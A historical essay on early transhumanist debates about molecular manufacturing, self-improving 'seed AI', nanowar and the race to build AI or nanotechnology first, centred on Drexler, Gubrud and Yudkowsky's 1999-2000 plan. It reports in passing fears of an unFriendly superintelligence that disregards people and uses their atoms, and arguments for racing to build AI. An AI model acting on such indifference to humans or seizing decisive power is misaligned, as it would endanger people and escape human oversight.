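# Friendly AI, Safe Nanotechnology and the Race to Build Them First in Early Transhumanist Thought

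## Molecular manufacturing, self-improving AI and the groups that debated them

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including ageing, death and the capacity of the brain. Around 2000 it had a few hundred active followers, who argued with one another mostly by email. Much of their correspondence was about two technologies that nobody had yet built. One was manufacturing by molecular machines, which they expected to make nearly every product cheap, including weapons. The other was an artificial intelligence that could improve its own design until it far surpassed its makers. Some came to believe that one or both might arrive within years, and that a safe version had to be built before a dangerous one.

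### Building with molecules

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, brought molecular manufacturing to a wide readership with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. In ordinary solution chemistry, molecules meet by chance. Drexler's central device, the assembler, is a proposed machine of molecular size that would bring a reactive molecule to a chosen spot on a workpiece, let it bond there, and go on to the next. A program would set where each molecule goes and in what order, so the machine could build a structure to atomic specification. In this method, known as positional chemistry, the position of the tool determines which bond forms.

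*Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reproduced the main figures from Drexler's later technical book, *Nanosystems*: a precision of about a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom, and more than a million operations a second for each device. GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether such machines were possible even in principle. Part of the dispute was about what Drexler had claimed. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he pointed out that he had never promised a machine that could make any object, and that *Engines of Creation* had conceded that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". By then he preferred to talk about nanofactories, desktop-sized boxes in which arrays of molecular devices make small parts and larger devices join them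 together.

The most important product an assembler or nanofactory could make is another assembler or nanofactory. Drexler estimated that a production system could double itself in under 10,000 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours. If doubling takes the full 10,000 seconds, one kilogram of machinery that only builds more machinery becomes 2ⁿ kilograms after *n* periods. That is about a tonne after ten periods (a little over a day), a thousand tonnes after twenty, and a million tonnes after thirty (about three and a half days). A machine that made a kilogram of goods every period but could not copy itself would have made thirty kilograms in the same time.

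This arithmetic leaves out raw material and power. Drexler guessed that the energy needed might be five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum, on the same scale as smelting metal from ore, so actual growth would fall below the calculated curve as fuel and feedstock ran short. But the early doublings are enough to explain why people thought of a race, since at this rate a one-day lead means having about 400 times as much machinery.

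Self-copying also suggests two dangers that are easy to confuse. Grey goo is an accident in which replicating machines escape and consume the living world to make more of themselves. Nanowar is a deliberate war fought with weapons that are made by molecular machines or are molecular machines themselves. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, distinguished the two in his session notes for the *Spring 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) of the Foresight Institute, the main nonprofit concerned with Drexler's ideas. Merkle thought that engineers could all but eliminate the accident, for instance by using a "broadcast architecture", in which assemblers act only on instructions sent from outside, so that a stray one would have no instructions to follow. He worried more about weapons, which would require active countermeasures prepared in advance.

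Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI, ranked the dangers the same way. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) called nanowar "far more likely, and far more deadly" than grey goo. The weapons need not be exotic, or even small. In *Re: No nanotech before AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) reckoned that the automated manufacture of plain diamond would be enough to give a country superiority in fighter jets, and that isotope separation and mass-produced nuclear bombs would soon follow. Fifteen years later, GiveWell also singled out drones and uranium centrifuges. On this view, a state could use molecular manufacturing to upset the military balance well before anyone had built a free-roaming replicator.

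### An AI that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky called the other technology seed AI. A seed AI begins with less than human ability, but it can understand and rewrite its own source code. Each improved version looks for the next improvement, and it may find ones that the earlier version would have missed. If the process keeps going, the program passes human ability. In these texts, the Singularity is the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. The name came from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. Yudkowsky's closest example of a seed AI was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Yudkowsky credited it with new results in game-playing and chip design.

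A hard takeoff is a very quick rise from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky (1996), at the age of seventeen, set out the simple arithmetic behind the expectation of one in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*. Computers double in speed every eighteen months while humans design them. If computers that match human researchers take over the work, the first doubling still takes eighteen months. The computers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months and the one after that takes four and a half. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, so Yudkowsky concluded, "Three years after computers match human researchers, computing power goes to infinity."

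He put the Singularity at about 2025, a date that can be reconstructed from his figures. He assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second and that the computers of 1996 performed 10¹². Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes about seventeen doublings, or twenty-five years, and the series adds the last three years.

In the same message he called these arguments "totally implausible". The series works only if nothing but thinking takes time, and chip factories and experiments do not speed up just because the designers think faster. A seed AI partly escapes this objection because it can improve its program without waiting for a new chip, but its progress then depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped lead a session on this question at the spring 2000 gathering. The notes for the session left open whether self-enhancing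 AI would accelerate to superintelligence or meet diminishing returns and progress slowly.

Uploading, which means running a particular human mind on a computer, was another way to a faster intelligence, and it appealed to people who feared that machines would leave them behind. A session at the same gathering was subtitled "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em". According to the session's notes, AI would probably be much easier than uploading and so would come first, and a workable upload might itself require superhuman intelligence.

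The nanocomputer, a computer with molecular components, links molecular manufacturing to AI. The notes for Bostrom's session gave two estimates of the hardware that a human-level AI would need: 10¹⁴ operations a second, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and 10¹⁷ or more, from others. Drexler had calculated that molecular computers could perform 10¹⁶ instructions a second for each watt of power. If an instruction counts as an operation, a molecular computer with the raw speed of a brain would draw ten watts, using the higher estimate of 10¹⁷.

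Speed is not intelligence, but with fast enough hardware a programmer can use search in place of insight. In 1997 the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by examining vastly more moves than he did, with far less understanding of any of them. Yudkowsky thought that a "brute-force" seed AI might make up for its stupidity in the same way, though he admitted that nobody knew whether search alone could reach human intelligence. If it could, AI would follow soon after nanotechnology. His two key questions for a world in which nanotechnology came first were military destabilisation and the effect of nanocomputers on AI. Nanocomputers would help anyone who had access to them build AI, whether or not they were careful.

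The dependence might also run the other way, with AI leading to nanotechnology. In March 1999, Billy Brown wrote on the Extropians mailing list that he expected a seed AI to pass through nanotechnology to something stranger so quickly that it would have no reason to care about its supply of atoms, including those in people's bodies. In *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Bostrom (1999) asked why it would not care.

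### The lists and the institutes

They had that exchange on the oldest transhumanist forum, the Extropy Institute's email list. Max More, a British-born philosopher, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. He founded the institute with Tom Bell in 1990, and the list followed in 1991, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report*. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, a word for growth without limit. More recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that the institute was the work of two graduate students with no money. The community had grown from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred by about 1990, according to *The Subculture*, a history of the movement. The Observer (1995) found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians among them. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* collects some 256,000 messages from twenty years, about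 thirty-five a day.

The Foresight Institute, whose copyright notice runs from 1986, was the nanotechnologists' main organization. In 2000 Drexler was its chairman and Christine Peterson its president. Its supporters, the Senior Associates, met for weekends in Palo Alto, and by then they discussed much more than chemistry. The theme for May 2000 was "Confronting Singularity". Peter Voss, an AI developer, led a session on the risks of "run-away AI", assuming that human-level AI was likely within five to thirty years. Josh Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, asked how to give machines a moral sense, and the economist Robin Hanson discussed the prospect of much faster economic growth. Neil Jacobstein, who was drafting safety guidelines for nanotechnology, had a session on controlling nanoweapons.

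Yudkowsky thought the Extropians talked too much, and in April 1999 he started a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) named the Extropians list as the new list's parent and repeated the complaints that the older list had too little on what to do now, that nobody on it had the resources to do anything, and that it had too many poor posts. He approved each subscriber himself, though he expected to relax the standard of dedication for "any random millionaire" who showed an interest. He also ruled out nearly all discussion of ethics and of whether a given future was desirable in principle, and told people who wanted to argue about that to use the Extropians list.

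The day after the launch, Burkhead (1999) parodied the announcement on the parent list. *LIST: the Gooies* copied it almost word for word to found the "Grey Gooians", who wanted to bring about grey goo as fast as possible.

SL4, a more open list, carried its first message on 6 February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for what he called future shock. People at level zero are comfortable with the technology of the day, those at level three with nanotechnology and human-level AI, and those at level four with the Singularity. In October 2000, Yudkowsky explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale was supposed to measure "what you could take in stride", though nearly everyone used it for what fascinated them. He also used it to advise writers not to take readers up more than two levels at once, since that might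 frighten them into opposition. SL4 was therefore for people who did not need this caution. It is hard to say how many people read the list, but according to the SL4 website, its chat room usually held a dozen people or more.

The last of the groups was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded it on 27 July 2000 and stated on its tax form that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The expected budget was small for such a purpose. In *The Plan to Singularity*, written before the institute existed, Yudkowsky had guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to begin and that $300,000 would secure three years.

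Largely the same people belonged to these groups. Yudkowsky was reading the Extropians list by 1996, and the Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* introduces him as a Senior Associate. He rushed to release a new version of his AI design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, in time for the May 2000 gathering. He was scheduled to present the new Singularity Institute at the next one, according to the programme of the Foresight Institute's *2000 Fall Foresight Gathering* (2000), on the same weekend that Drexler and Vinge spoke. Bell, co-founder of the Extropy Institute, was master of ceremonies. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was scheduled to talk about money; five years later he was matching donations to the Singularity Institute. The Extropy Institute lent the server for SL4's first online chat in February 2002, as Yudkowsky told subscribers in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM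 EST* (2002).

### Three races

These people had so much in common that they tended to use the same shorthand. In their writing, "we have to get there first" could mean any of three things.

The race could be to build AI before nanotechnological weapons, as in *The Plan to Singularity*, where AI is meant to save people from nanowar. It could also be to build Friendly AI before unFriendly AI, which need not involve nanotechnology. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for an AI designed to be benevolent and to remain so as it changes itself. An unFriendly AI lacks that design and may be hostile or simply indifferent to people. Or the race could be for responsible developers to build molecular manufacturing before irresponsible ones do, which had been Drexler's concern since 1986.

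Success in one of these races can cause trouble in another. If developers rush a seed AI to completion to prevent nanowar, it may turn out to be unFriendly. And if responsible developers build the first assembler and sell nanocomputers, a careless programmer could use them to run an AI by brute force.

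## 1986 to early 1999: Who should build nanotechnology first

Drexler argued for hurrying nanotechnology before anyone in this circle proposed hurrying AI. He made the argument in "Dangers and Hopes", the last part of *Engines of Creation*. *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006) reissued the book with a letter about the twenty years since it first appeared.

### Drexler's leading force

Drexler's worry was political as much as technical. He thought that a state with assemblers and AI could not only destroy cities, as nuclear weapons can, but also govern them. It could quickly multiply its arsenal and send machines to infiltrate and hold foreign territory. It could also do without its own workers, which would remove one of a tyrant's main reasons for keeping his subjects alive.

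Drexler considered several ways to prevent the technology from being built and saw problems with each. A scientist can refuse to do the research, but others will carry it on. Citizens can press for a ban, but such campaigns succeed only where citizens have power, so a successful one would give the lead to a more repressive state. A global treaty would avoid this but would be hard to enforce, because the research that leads to assemblers is in chemistry, biotechnology and computing, which small laboratories pursue for medical and commercial reasons, without rare isotopes that an inspector could count. A power that wanted to suppress the research by force would have to conquer the world first.

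If nobody can prevent assemblers from being built, somebody will build them first. Drexler called whoever is ahead the "leading force", and he wanted the democracies to hold that position together. He also saw a use for restraint and international agreements, for instance to discourage work on military replicators. Their purpose, like that of the lead, was to gain time to build defences.

Engineers could begin on these defences early through what Drexler called "design-ahead", which meant using known physics to design machines before anyone had the tools to make them. The first assemblers would then work in confinement. For example, he proposed a sealed, microscopic laboratory that would let information out but destroy its contents if anyone tried to break in. Researchers could use it to study molecular machines without releasing any.

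The active shield would come next. It would consist of machines spread through the environment to recognise and destroy dangerous replicators, which Drexler compared to the white blood cells of the immune system. He wanted designers to build in limits so that nobody could use a shield to attack. The shield would have to be in place early because replicators keep doubling in number. One that arrives a few days late may have to destroy thousands of tonnes of them instead of a speck.

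The role of AI in this plan is to do engineering. Drexler distinguished technical AI, which solves design problems, from social AI, which understands people, and he expected technical AI to drive the race. In what he called automated engineering, a program takes a broad specification and works out a detailed design with little or no human help. Running on molecular electronics, it might work a million times faster than human engineers, and so finish a shield that people could not complete in time. It could equally well design the replicators the shield was meant to stop, so the leading force would have to be ahead in AI as well as in chemistry. Drexler also counted thinking machines among the dangers, but he saw AI and assemblers as parts of a single race, each speeding up the other, and he did not propose finishing one to forestall the other.

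Drexler later decided that nobody needs to build tiny self-replicating machines, writing in the 2006 letter that nanofactories would be simpler and more efficient. That removes much of the risk of grey goo. It does less to address the race to build nanotechnology first, since he also expected a ten-kilogram factory to make ten kilograms of products in hours or less, and the products could be weapons or more factories.

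His circle expected the race to be tense. The Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of the popular book *Unbounding the Future*, describes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe follows with some hostility, and the United States trails but is gaining speed. Military strategists in all three play nanotechnology war games and "come away shaken", because the longer they look, the more ways they find for the side with better technology to win.

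### Why rivals would strike first

Drexler's plan works only if the leading force stays ahead long enough to finish its shields and its rivals leave it alone until then. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, doubted both in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper he wrote for a Foresight Institute conference.

Gubrud thought no race existed yet because nobody was close to building assemblers. He expected one to start when they looked achievable in perhaps five years of effort. The United States, Japan and Europe would lead, and Russia, China, India and Israel would join. Because the cost of finishing early rises steeply, even a crash programme would gain only a few years, and countries that could not afford one would not be far behind. In those few years the winner would have to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented competitors from arising.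 Gubrud thought it unlikely that any nation would get a lead that decisive. Nuclear weapons would continue to deter attack until nanotechnology was very refined, and the leaders of a democracy would be unlikely to start a war against a large country that had not provoked them. He therefore expected several powers to arm themselves at about the same time.

Gubrud used two ideas from Cold War strategy to argue that these powers could not coexist safely. An arms race is unstable if getting ahead brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable if moving first does. He said that molecular manufacturing would make both unstable.

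The arms race would be unstable because replicators multiply by doubling. Gubrud supposed that mature replicators might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, the thirty doublings that turn a kilogram into a million tonnes take seven and a half hours. A country that began half an hour late would have a quarter of its rival's machinery, and one that began an hour late would have a sixteenth. Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one imbalance might be enough for a successful surprise attack. The leader would have to use its advantage quickly or lose it, because its growth would slow once it ran short of matter and energy, and the other side would catch up. He expected early systems to be slower and to need special vats and feedstocks.

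The crisis would be unstable because the two forces would be mixed together. In the Cold War neither side gained by striking first, because each could hide missile submarines in the ocean and no first strike could destroy them all. Gubrud argued that nothing as large as a submarine could hide in water full of miniature sensors. The rivals' small weapons would fill the same seas and orbits, ever closer together. If one side attacked everywhere at once, the other side's warning could travel no faster than light, and processing would delay it further. The closer the machines were, the less time the victim would have to respond and the more the attacker would gain by going first.

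Nuclear deterrence had other supports that he thought would give way:

- Once each side had hundreds of deliverable warheads, a few more or fewer hardly mattered. With replicators, a small difference in starting time or copying speed could decide the war.
- Generals knew what a nuclear bomb would do. They would know much less about arsenals that were new, untested and secret, or that existed only as designs ready for manufacture.
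- Governments could tell a nuclear attack from peace. Sabotage devices the size of insects could enter a country as spies and later disable its weapons, and their discovery might be the last warning it got.
- Nobody could shelter a whole population from nuclear war. Assemblers could dig deep shelters for everyone in perhaps a matter of days, and a government that had them might begin to think it could win.

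He also gave reasons why nuclear deterrence might survive. Molecular machines would probably be sensitive to radiation. The world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and with nanotechnology a state could have millions, including some designed to poison whole regions against hostile machines. He called the result a new balance of terror that was "perhaps still unstable". This is more hesitant than his conclusion that deterrence "will become obsolete". His case is strongest for war at sea and in space, and weaker for attacks on the homeland of a power with a large nuclear arsenal.

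Gubrud thought AI could produce the same dilemmas without any assemblers. People limited the pace of the Cold War because they tire, make mistakes and object to being sent to war. A government with machines that could replace them in factories and on battlefields could order a military build-up "without delay or resistance". The worst case was for assemblers to arrive with or after advanced AI, which would then turn the first assembler into a deployed arsenal too fast for anyone to control. If assemblers came early, the world would have a better chance to get used to them. If this part of his analysis is right, it is a reason not to build AI first, at least where governments would own it.

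Gubrud's remedy was arms control. He admitted that inspectors could hardly verify a ban on using assemblers in weapons factories. But he argued that the greatest threat was the quantity of arms, and that governments could let one another check that no large buildup was under way. He wanted an immediate treaty against space weapons and, eventually, a single international security system.

### Attack and defence on the Extropians list

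Gubrud's paper soon reached the transhumanists. Porter (1998) listed it in *Active shields / grey goo URLs*, along with Drexler's chapter on the dangers of nanotechnology and his definition of an active shield. By then the Extropians had been arguing for months about whether a shield could work.

In August 1997 Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience researcher in Stockholm, tried to design an immune system for a body, a factory or a city, and Yudkowsky tried to break it. Sandberg began with walls of inert diamond around the system and between its compartments. Fine pipes inside the walls would hold long molecules that broke or vibrated when disturbed. If attackers got into a compartment, the defenders would seal it off with more diamond. They would then make "antibodies", simple molecules that stick to a particular kind of attacker and clump the attackers together, and "macrophages" that take them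 apart. Sandberg thought defence was easier because an attacking machine has to reproduce, breach walls and protect itself, while an antibody only has to be made and sent.

Yudkowsky replied that he was talking about "black goo", which was designed for attack and whose owner could use anything up to nuclear weapons. Such an attacker could use explosives to blast away a rigid city layer by layer until it was the size of an apple core. If goo surrounded the city, the goo would have unlimited material and the city would not, so the city would be destroyed even if each side lost equal amounts. A nuclear explosion would also mix the city's outer defenders into the surrounding goo, where the attackers would outnumber them.

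He conceded that if destroying is easier than building, a defender who finds a few spores early can burn them, and that keeping a mass inert may be easier than keeping it active. But the defences would then have to be everywhere, in the air, in the water and even in the Earth's molten core, to keep goo from getting established. Since they might still fail, he proposed a "Directive of Evacuation" to move everyone into separate space colonies before releasing nanotechnology. The same year, Gubrud dismissed escape into space as fantasy, because a war would follow the settlers.

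Neither Sandberg nor Yudkowsky had much evidence. Yudkowsky said he based his picture of the battle partly on Conway's Game of Life, a computer simulation in which one stray cell can wreck an elaborate pattern, and he acknowledged that molecules are far more robust. They disagreed less about the chemistry than about what a shield has to withstand. Sandberg wanted to stop other molecular machines, while Yudkowsky wanted the city to survive whatever an enemy would really use.

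In February 1998 Sandberg conceded that molecular defences would not stop large weapons, because a bomb hidden in a van kills over a much wider area than its victims can search. Wei Dai, another subscriber, replied that nanotechnology would make sensors cheap enough to put a nuclear detector on every street corner, and that armour made of cooperating machines could shrink the area in which a bomb kills.

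By 5 January 1999 Yudkowsky had concluded that active shields were "a pipe dream". He thought they might cope with malfunctioning assemblers, but that "military red goo will win every single time". He called Gubrud's paper the only halfway sane analysis he had seen, but drew a blunter conclusion from it than Gubrud had. He thought mutual deterrence would fail, nuclear powers that felt threatened might strike first, and the world would blow up.

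A few days later, Sandberg objected that rejecting a shield because it cannot stop a hydrogen bomb is like asking an elevator's security system to work against somebody who blows up the building. He added that a nuclear weapon is useless if its owner does not know where to aim or cannot bear the political consequences. He wanted someone to match each weapon against each countermeasure and find the gaps. Forrest Bishop, a Senior Associate of the Foresight Institute, offered some countermeasures. He argued that bulk is a defence, since all the nuclear weapons in the world would barely dent Mount Everest, and that a nuclear bomb has a minimum size, which makes it easier to detect. He thought distance helped most, and noted that the advantage has shifted between attack and defence many times in history.

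Sandberg was right that nobody had done the analysis. But in Drexler's plan the shield has to keep a civilisation alive, so it must work as part of a defence against every weapon at once. Bishop's mountain would protect a garrison but nobody outside it. Another difficulty was that weapons might replicate in hiding. Later in January Billy Brown argued that an attack on the planet would need large machines, which are hard to conceal. Yudkowsky imagined a speck of dust that lands on the sea, sinks, multiplies on the bottom and builds its bombs there, with anything large disguised as rock. To defend against that, he wrote, "you'd better be prepared to sterilize the oceans".

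### From enthusiasm to hurry

Two years earlier, none of this had troubled Yudkowsky. In November 1996 he introduced himself to an admirer of nanotechnology in a message that did not mention weapons. He complained only that the man had overlooked how nanotechnology could enhance intelligence, which Yudkowsky thought mattered more than the "materialist Utopia" it promised. He thought a society like the one in *The Diamond Age*, Neal Stephenson's novel about a world accustomed to nanotechnology, was unlikely because the era of merely human minds would end first.

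By 8 September 1998 Yudkowsky saw the Singularity as an escape from war. A subscriber called den Otter wanted transhumanists to get rich, set up a laboratory and create superintelligence by gradually enhancing human beings, because he thought nobody could rely on surviving a Singularity that began with a machine. Yudkowsky agreed that one could not assume a 90 per cent chance of survival, but he thought the world was so unstable that it was bound to end in nuclear war, nanowar or a Singularity. He said enhancement would take a decade or more, because it would have to begin in infancy to have its full effect, and "I can't rely on the world surviving that long."

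On 7 December 1998 Brown asked Yudkowsky why anyone should build a seed AI. "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists," Yudkowsky replied. He expected grey goo within a few years and said he could not even try to slow nanotechnology down, because that would put it in the hands of Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex, a company working towards assemblers. This is Drexler's argument against a local ban. Yudkowsky applied it to AI in the same message, arguing that someone would build one eventually, so the question was who would do it and when.

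Yudkowsky's plan differs from Drexler's only in the technology the leader builds. Drexler's leading force builds the same technology as its rivals and uses its lead to prepare a defence. Yudkowsky had given up on that defence, so he wanted to win with AI, which would make the contest between nanotechnic powers irrelevant. This also assumes that AI can arrive first and that it will then prevent the war. He did not start comparing arrival dates until later in 1999.

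In *Major Technologies*, a message sent a few hours before the one about the pipe dream, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that AI could not wait for nanotechnology to supply better computers. Once those computers existed, someone would have to attempt a Singularity, but a seed AI written for unlimited computing power would need months of debugging, and someone would destroy the Earth in the meantime. He therefore thought humanity's main hope was a "quick kill via AI", preferably through an open-source project on the scale of Linux. As a stopgap, he recommended that Zyvex make its researchers work in threes and take truth tests. He also recommended that it keep its equipment on the Moon beside a nuclear weapon, though he thought this unlikely to happen. He expected the outcome to be settled by about 2025, and no earlier than 2005 or later than 2040.

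Brown did not believe in the emergency. He had written in December that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, and that the more ambitious devices would have more distinct parts than all of current civilisation. Until someone removed the design bottleneck, he expected progress to come "in baby steps", with no group getting far ahead of the rest. He also preferred this outcome, because he trusted no single being with unlimited power and thought people were more likely to come through a Singularity well if many near-equals brought it about and kept one another in check.

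He made an exception for the case where automated engineering came well before the first assembler. The designs would then be ready, and whoever first put nanotechnology to military use would need only a few weeks' lead to dominate the world. Sandberg (1999) asked what assumptions that prediction was based on. Brown answered that he did not think this was the most likely case, since automated engineering was progressing slowly.

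Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought a sudden breakthrough would be better than slow progress. A sudden, mature nanotechnology would let the winner take over "without much fuss" and even evacuate the planet if necessary. If progress was slow, several countries would compete and fight with half-finished weapons, and he expected nanotechnology to start out primitive. So Brown's best point did not reassure him. If no group can leap ahead, no group can conquer the rest, but the world then has the rough equality that Gubrud considered most dangerous. Brown's point does count against the deadline of "a few years". If even one assembler is harder to design than a space shuttle, there was more time to decide what to build first.

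Yudkowsky (2008) later explained in *Raised in Technophilia* how he had come to his position. As a boy, he learned to regard people who warned about technology as opponents of progress. He first began to doubt this view in "1997 or 1998", when he heard fellow enthusiasts say that nanotechnology would be easy to manage and talk of unassailable diamond walls. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. By the end of the debate he had noticed, for the first time, that the survival of intelligent life was at risk as well as individual lives. The exchange with Sandberg fits this description, except that Sandberg had said explicitly that he was not designing an invulnerable system.

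In the memoir, Yudkowsky wrote that this discovery should have made him rethink everything he had concluded while he believed the future was safe. Instead he decided to go "full steam ahead on AI", as he had always planned, "but now, with a different reason". The dated messages support this account. The plan could still have been right, but he had chosen it before he saw any danger in technology and did not reconsider it once he did. When Brown called a self-enhancing mind extremely dangerous, Yudkowsky replied that someone would build it anyway, that there were perhaps three people he might trust, including himself, and that he would "trust an AI over any of us".

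## 1999 and 2000: A plan to build AI before nanotechnological war

In March 1999, two months after he had dismissed active shields, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He thought a seed AI would most realistically pass human ability in 2020 and that nanowar would come before 2015. If things moved as fast as possible, Elisson, the seed AI he was designing, might succeed in 2006, but nanowar might start in 2003. The war came first in both scenarios, which was why he was not "being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept".

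The 70 per cent left over from Yudkowsky's 30 per cent chance of "making it" includes more than extinction by nanotechnology. On the same day, he called humanity's treatment by the "Powers", his word for minds far beyond the human level, "a fifty-fifty coinflip". If "making it" means surviving the Singularity, a 30 per cent chance of doing so implies a 60 per cent chance of reaching one, and the Powers account for 30 of the 70 points. If it only means reaching a Singularity, the 70 per cent still has to cover nuclear war and bad luck. Four days later, Yudkowsky imagined a civilisation that learned to live with military nanotechnology and was close to building a seed AI when a comet destroyed it.

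Yudkowsky did not explain how he arrived at 30 per cent. When Burkhead, who thought little of the whole discussion, called the figure bizarre, Yudkowsky replied that Earth obviously had a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed, and asked why the chance could not be 10, 70 or 95 per cent. This was a reason not to rule out a high figure, but not evidence for one.

A month later, before dawn on 28 April 1999, Yudkowsky wrote in his notes that he might be able to map out the full path to the Singularity. He had started from the seed AI and worked backwards, through the tools its programmers would need, to a project that somebody could begin at once. He announced the result, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), to the Extropians on 1 January 2000. The plan was 403 kilobytes long and set a target date of 2010, "assuming we get started soon".

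He called the plan an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it described how to change the future rather than predicting it. The plan would succeed if there were at least one being with greater than human intelligence and enough power to prevent catastrophe. It would fail if something destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, though he thought a war that killed billions would probably count as a partial failure.

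### CRNS dates and the target of 2010

To decide what to build, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and nobody intervened. He called this its CRNS date, for "Current Rate No Singularity". For nanotechnology, he started with Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995, and adjusted it for what had happened since. He gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, a 65 per cent chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier.

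The last column, which is not his, gives the number of years from 2000 to each CRNS date, divided by ten. This is how many times faster than its pace in 2000 a technology would have to progress to be ready by 2010.

| Technology | CRNS date | Speed-up needed to finish by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2012, later 2010 or earlier | – |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 | 1.5 times |
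| AI | 2020 | 2 times |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 | 2 times |
| Useful work by people whose brains were modified in childhood | 2030 | 3 times |
| Uploading | 2040 | 4 times |
| Ubiquitous uploading | 2060 | 6 times |

Each date assumes that none of the other technologies is available yet. The date for AI assumes that programmers have no nanocomputers, and the date for uploading assumes that there are no molecular machines to scan a brain. The dates are therefore poor forecasts, since nanotechnology would probably speed up everything below it in the table. But they are suited to finding deadlines, because a technology that needs nanotechnology cannot arrive before it.

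By these figures, AI was about ten years behind nanotechnology. If the probability outside each of Yudkowsky's ranges is split equally between earlier and later dates, nanotechnology had a 97.5 per cent chance of existing by 2020, so an AI that arrived on its CRNS date would almost certainly be too late. Linear interpolation between his points gives an AI finished in 2010 about a 63 per cent chance of coming first, and one finished in 2005 about an 88 per cent chance. After he moved the even-odds date for nanotechnology to 2010, an AI finished that year had an even chance at best. He therefore set the target at 2010 and said that 2005 would be better.

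Yudkowsky ruled out uploading because of the thirty-year gap and because he thought the technology was much harder to accelerate than AI. A week after the announcement, he added that uploading was an advanced use of nanotechnology that would come after nanotechnological weapons, while an AI could run on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputer. The previous March, he had guessed that a human being could become the first Power in 2025 at the earliest, and more realistically in 2040.

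Yudkowsky set AI apart from the headbands and the re-engineered adults because he judged it easy to invest in and comparatively easy to speed up. The dates alone did not favor AI, since the headbands had the same date and the re-engineered adults came five years sooner. He gave a source only for the nanotechnology date, and wrote that he might explain the other numbers on a separate page some day. The whole schedule therefore depends on a ten-year gap between the nanotechnology date, which he adjusted from one expert's guess, and the AI date, which was his own guess.

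### Choosing between futures

Appendix A of the plan sets out a rule for choosing what to do, which Yudkowsky called "navigation". An action changes the probabilities of the possible futures. To find its value, one multiplies the probability of each future by how good that future would be, and adds up the results:

value of an action = sum over all futures of (probability of the future, given the action) × (value of the future)

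The best action is the one with the highest total. In his example, action 1 has a 30 per cent chance of leading to nanowar and a 50 per cent chance of leading to a Singularity. Action 2 lowers the chance of nanowar to 20 per cent, but it also lowers the chance of a Singularity to 45 per cent. The chance of neither is 20 per cent under action 1 and 35 per cent under action 2.

He did not say which action is better, and nobody can say without putting values on the futures. Suppose, using values that are not his, that a Singularity is worth 1, nanowar 0, and any future with neither *v*. Action 1 is then worth 0.50 + 0.20*v*, and action 2 is worth 0.45 + 0.35*v*. Action 2, the safer course, is therefore better only if a future with neither is worth more than a third as much as a Singularity.

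One way to choose *v* is to treat such a world as a postponement and set *v* to its chance of still reaching a Singularity later. If that chance is 30 per cent, the figure from March 1999, action 1 wins by 0.560 to 0.555, but if it is 40 per cent, action 2 wins by 0.59 to 0.58. Yudkowsky's rule was that if small changes in the model change the advice, navigation is the wrong skill for making the decision. He also said that he had never used the arithmetic directly, only as a source of rules of thumb. One was that an action's importance depends on how far it shifts the probabilities between futures and how much those futures differ.

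Yudkowsky could draw clear advice about nanotechnology from these rules because he did not believe in the third kind of future. He expected human life as it was to end in one of two ways, "when we blow ourselves up or invent better minds". If those are the only endings, *v* drops out, and the best action is the one that makes a Singularity most likely. He projected that if nobody intervened, nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world.

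Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to people who preferred uploading. Even if minds that began as human would turn out nicer than minds that began as programs, that would not justify sabotaging AI, because fighting among Singularitarians would make both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely. He also doubted that minds that began as human would be nicer. In October 1999 he quoted Xiaoguang Li's summary of the argument, which was that Powers that grew out of human beings would be no more likely to be benevolent than Powers designed from scratch, because evolution is messy and the emotions it left behind make minds inconsistent.

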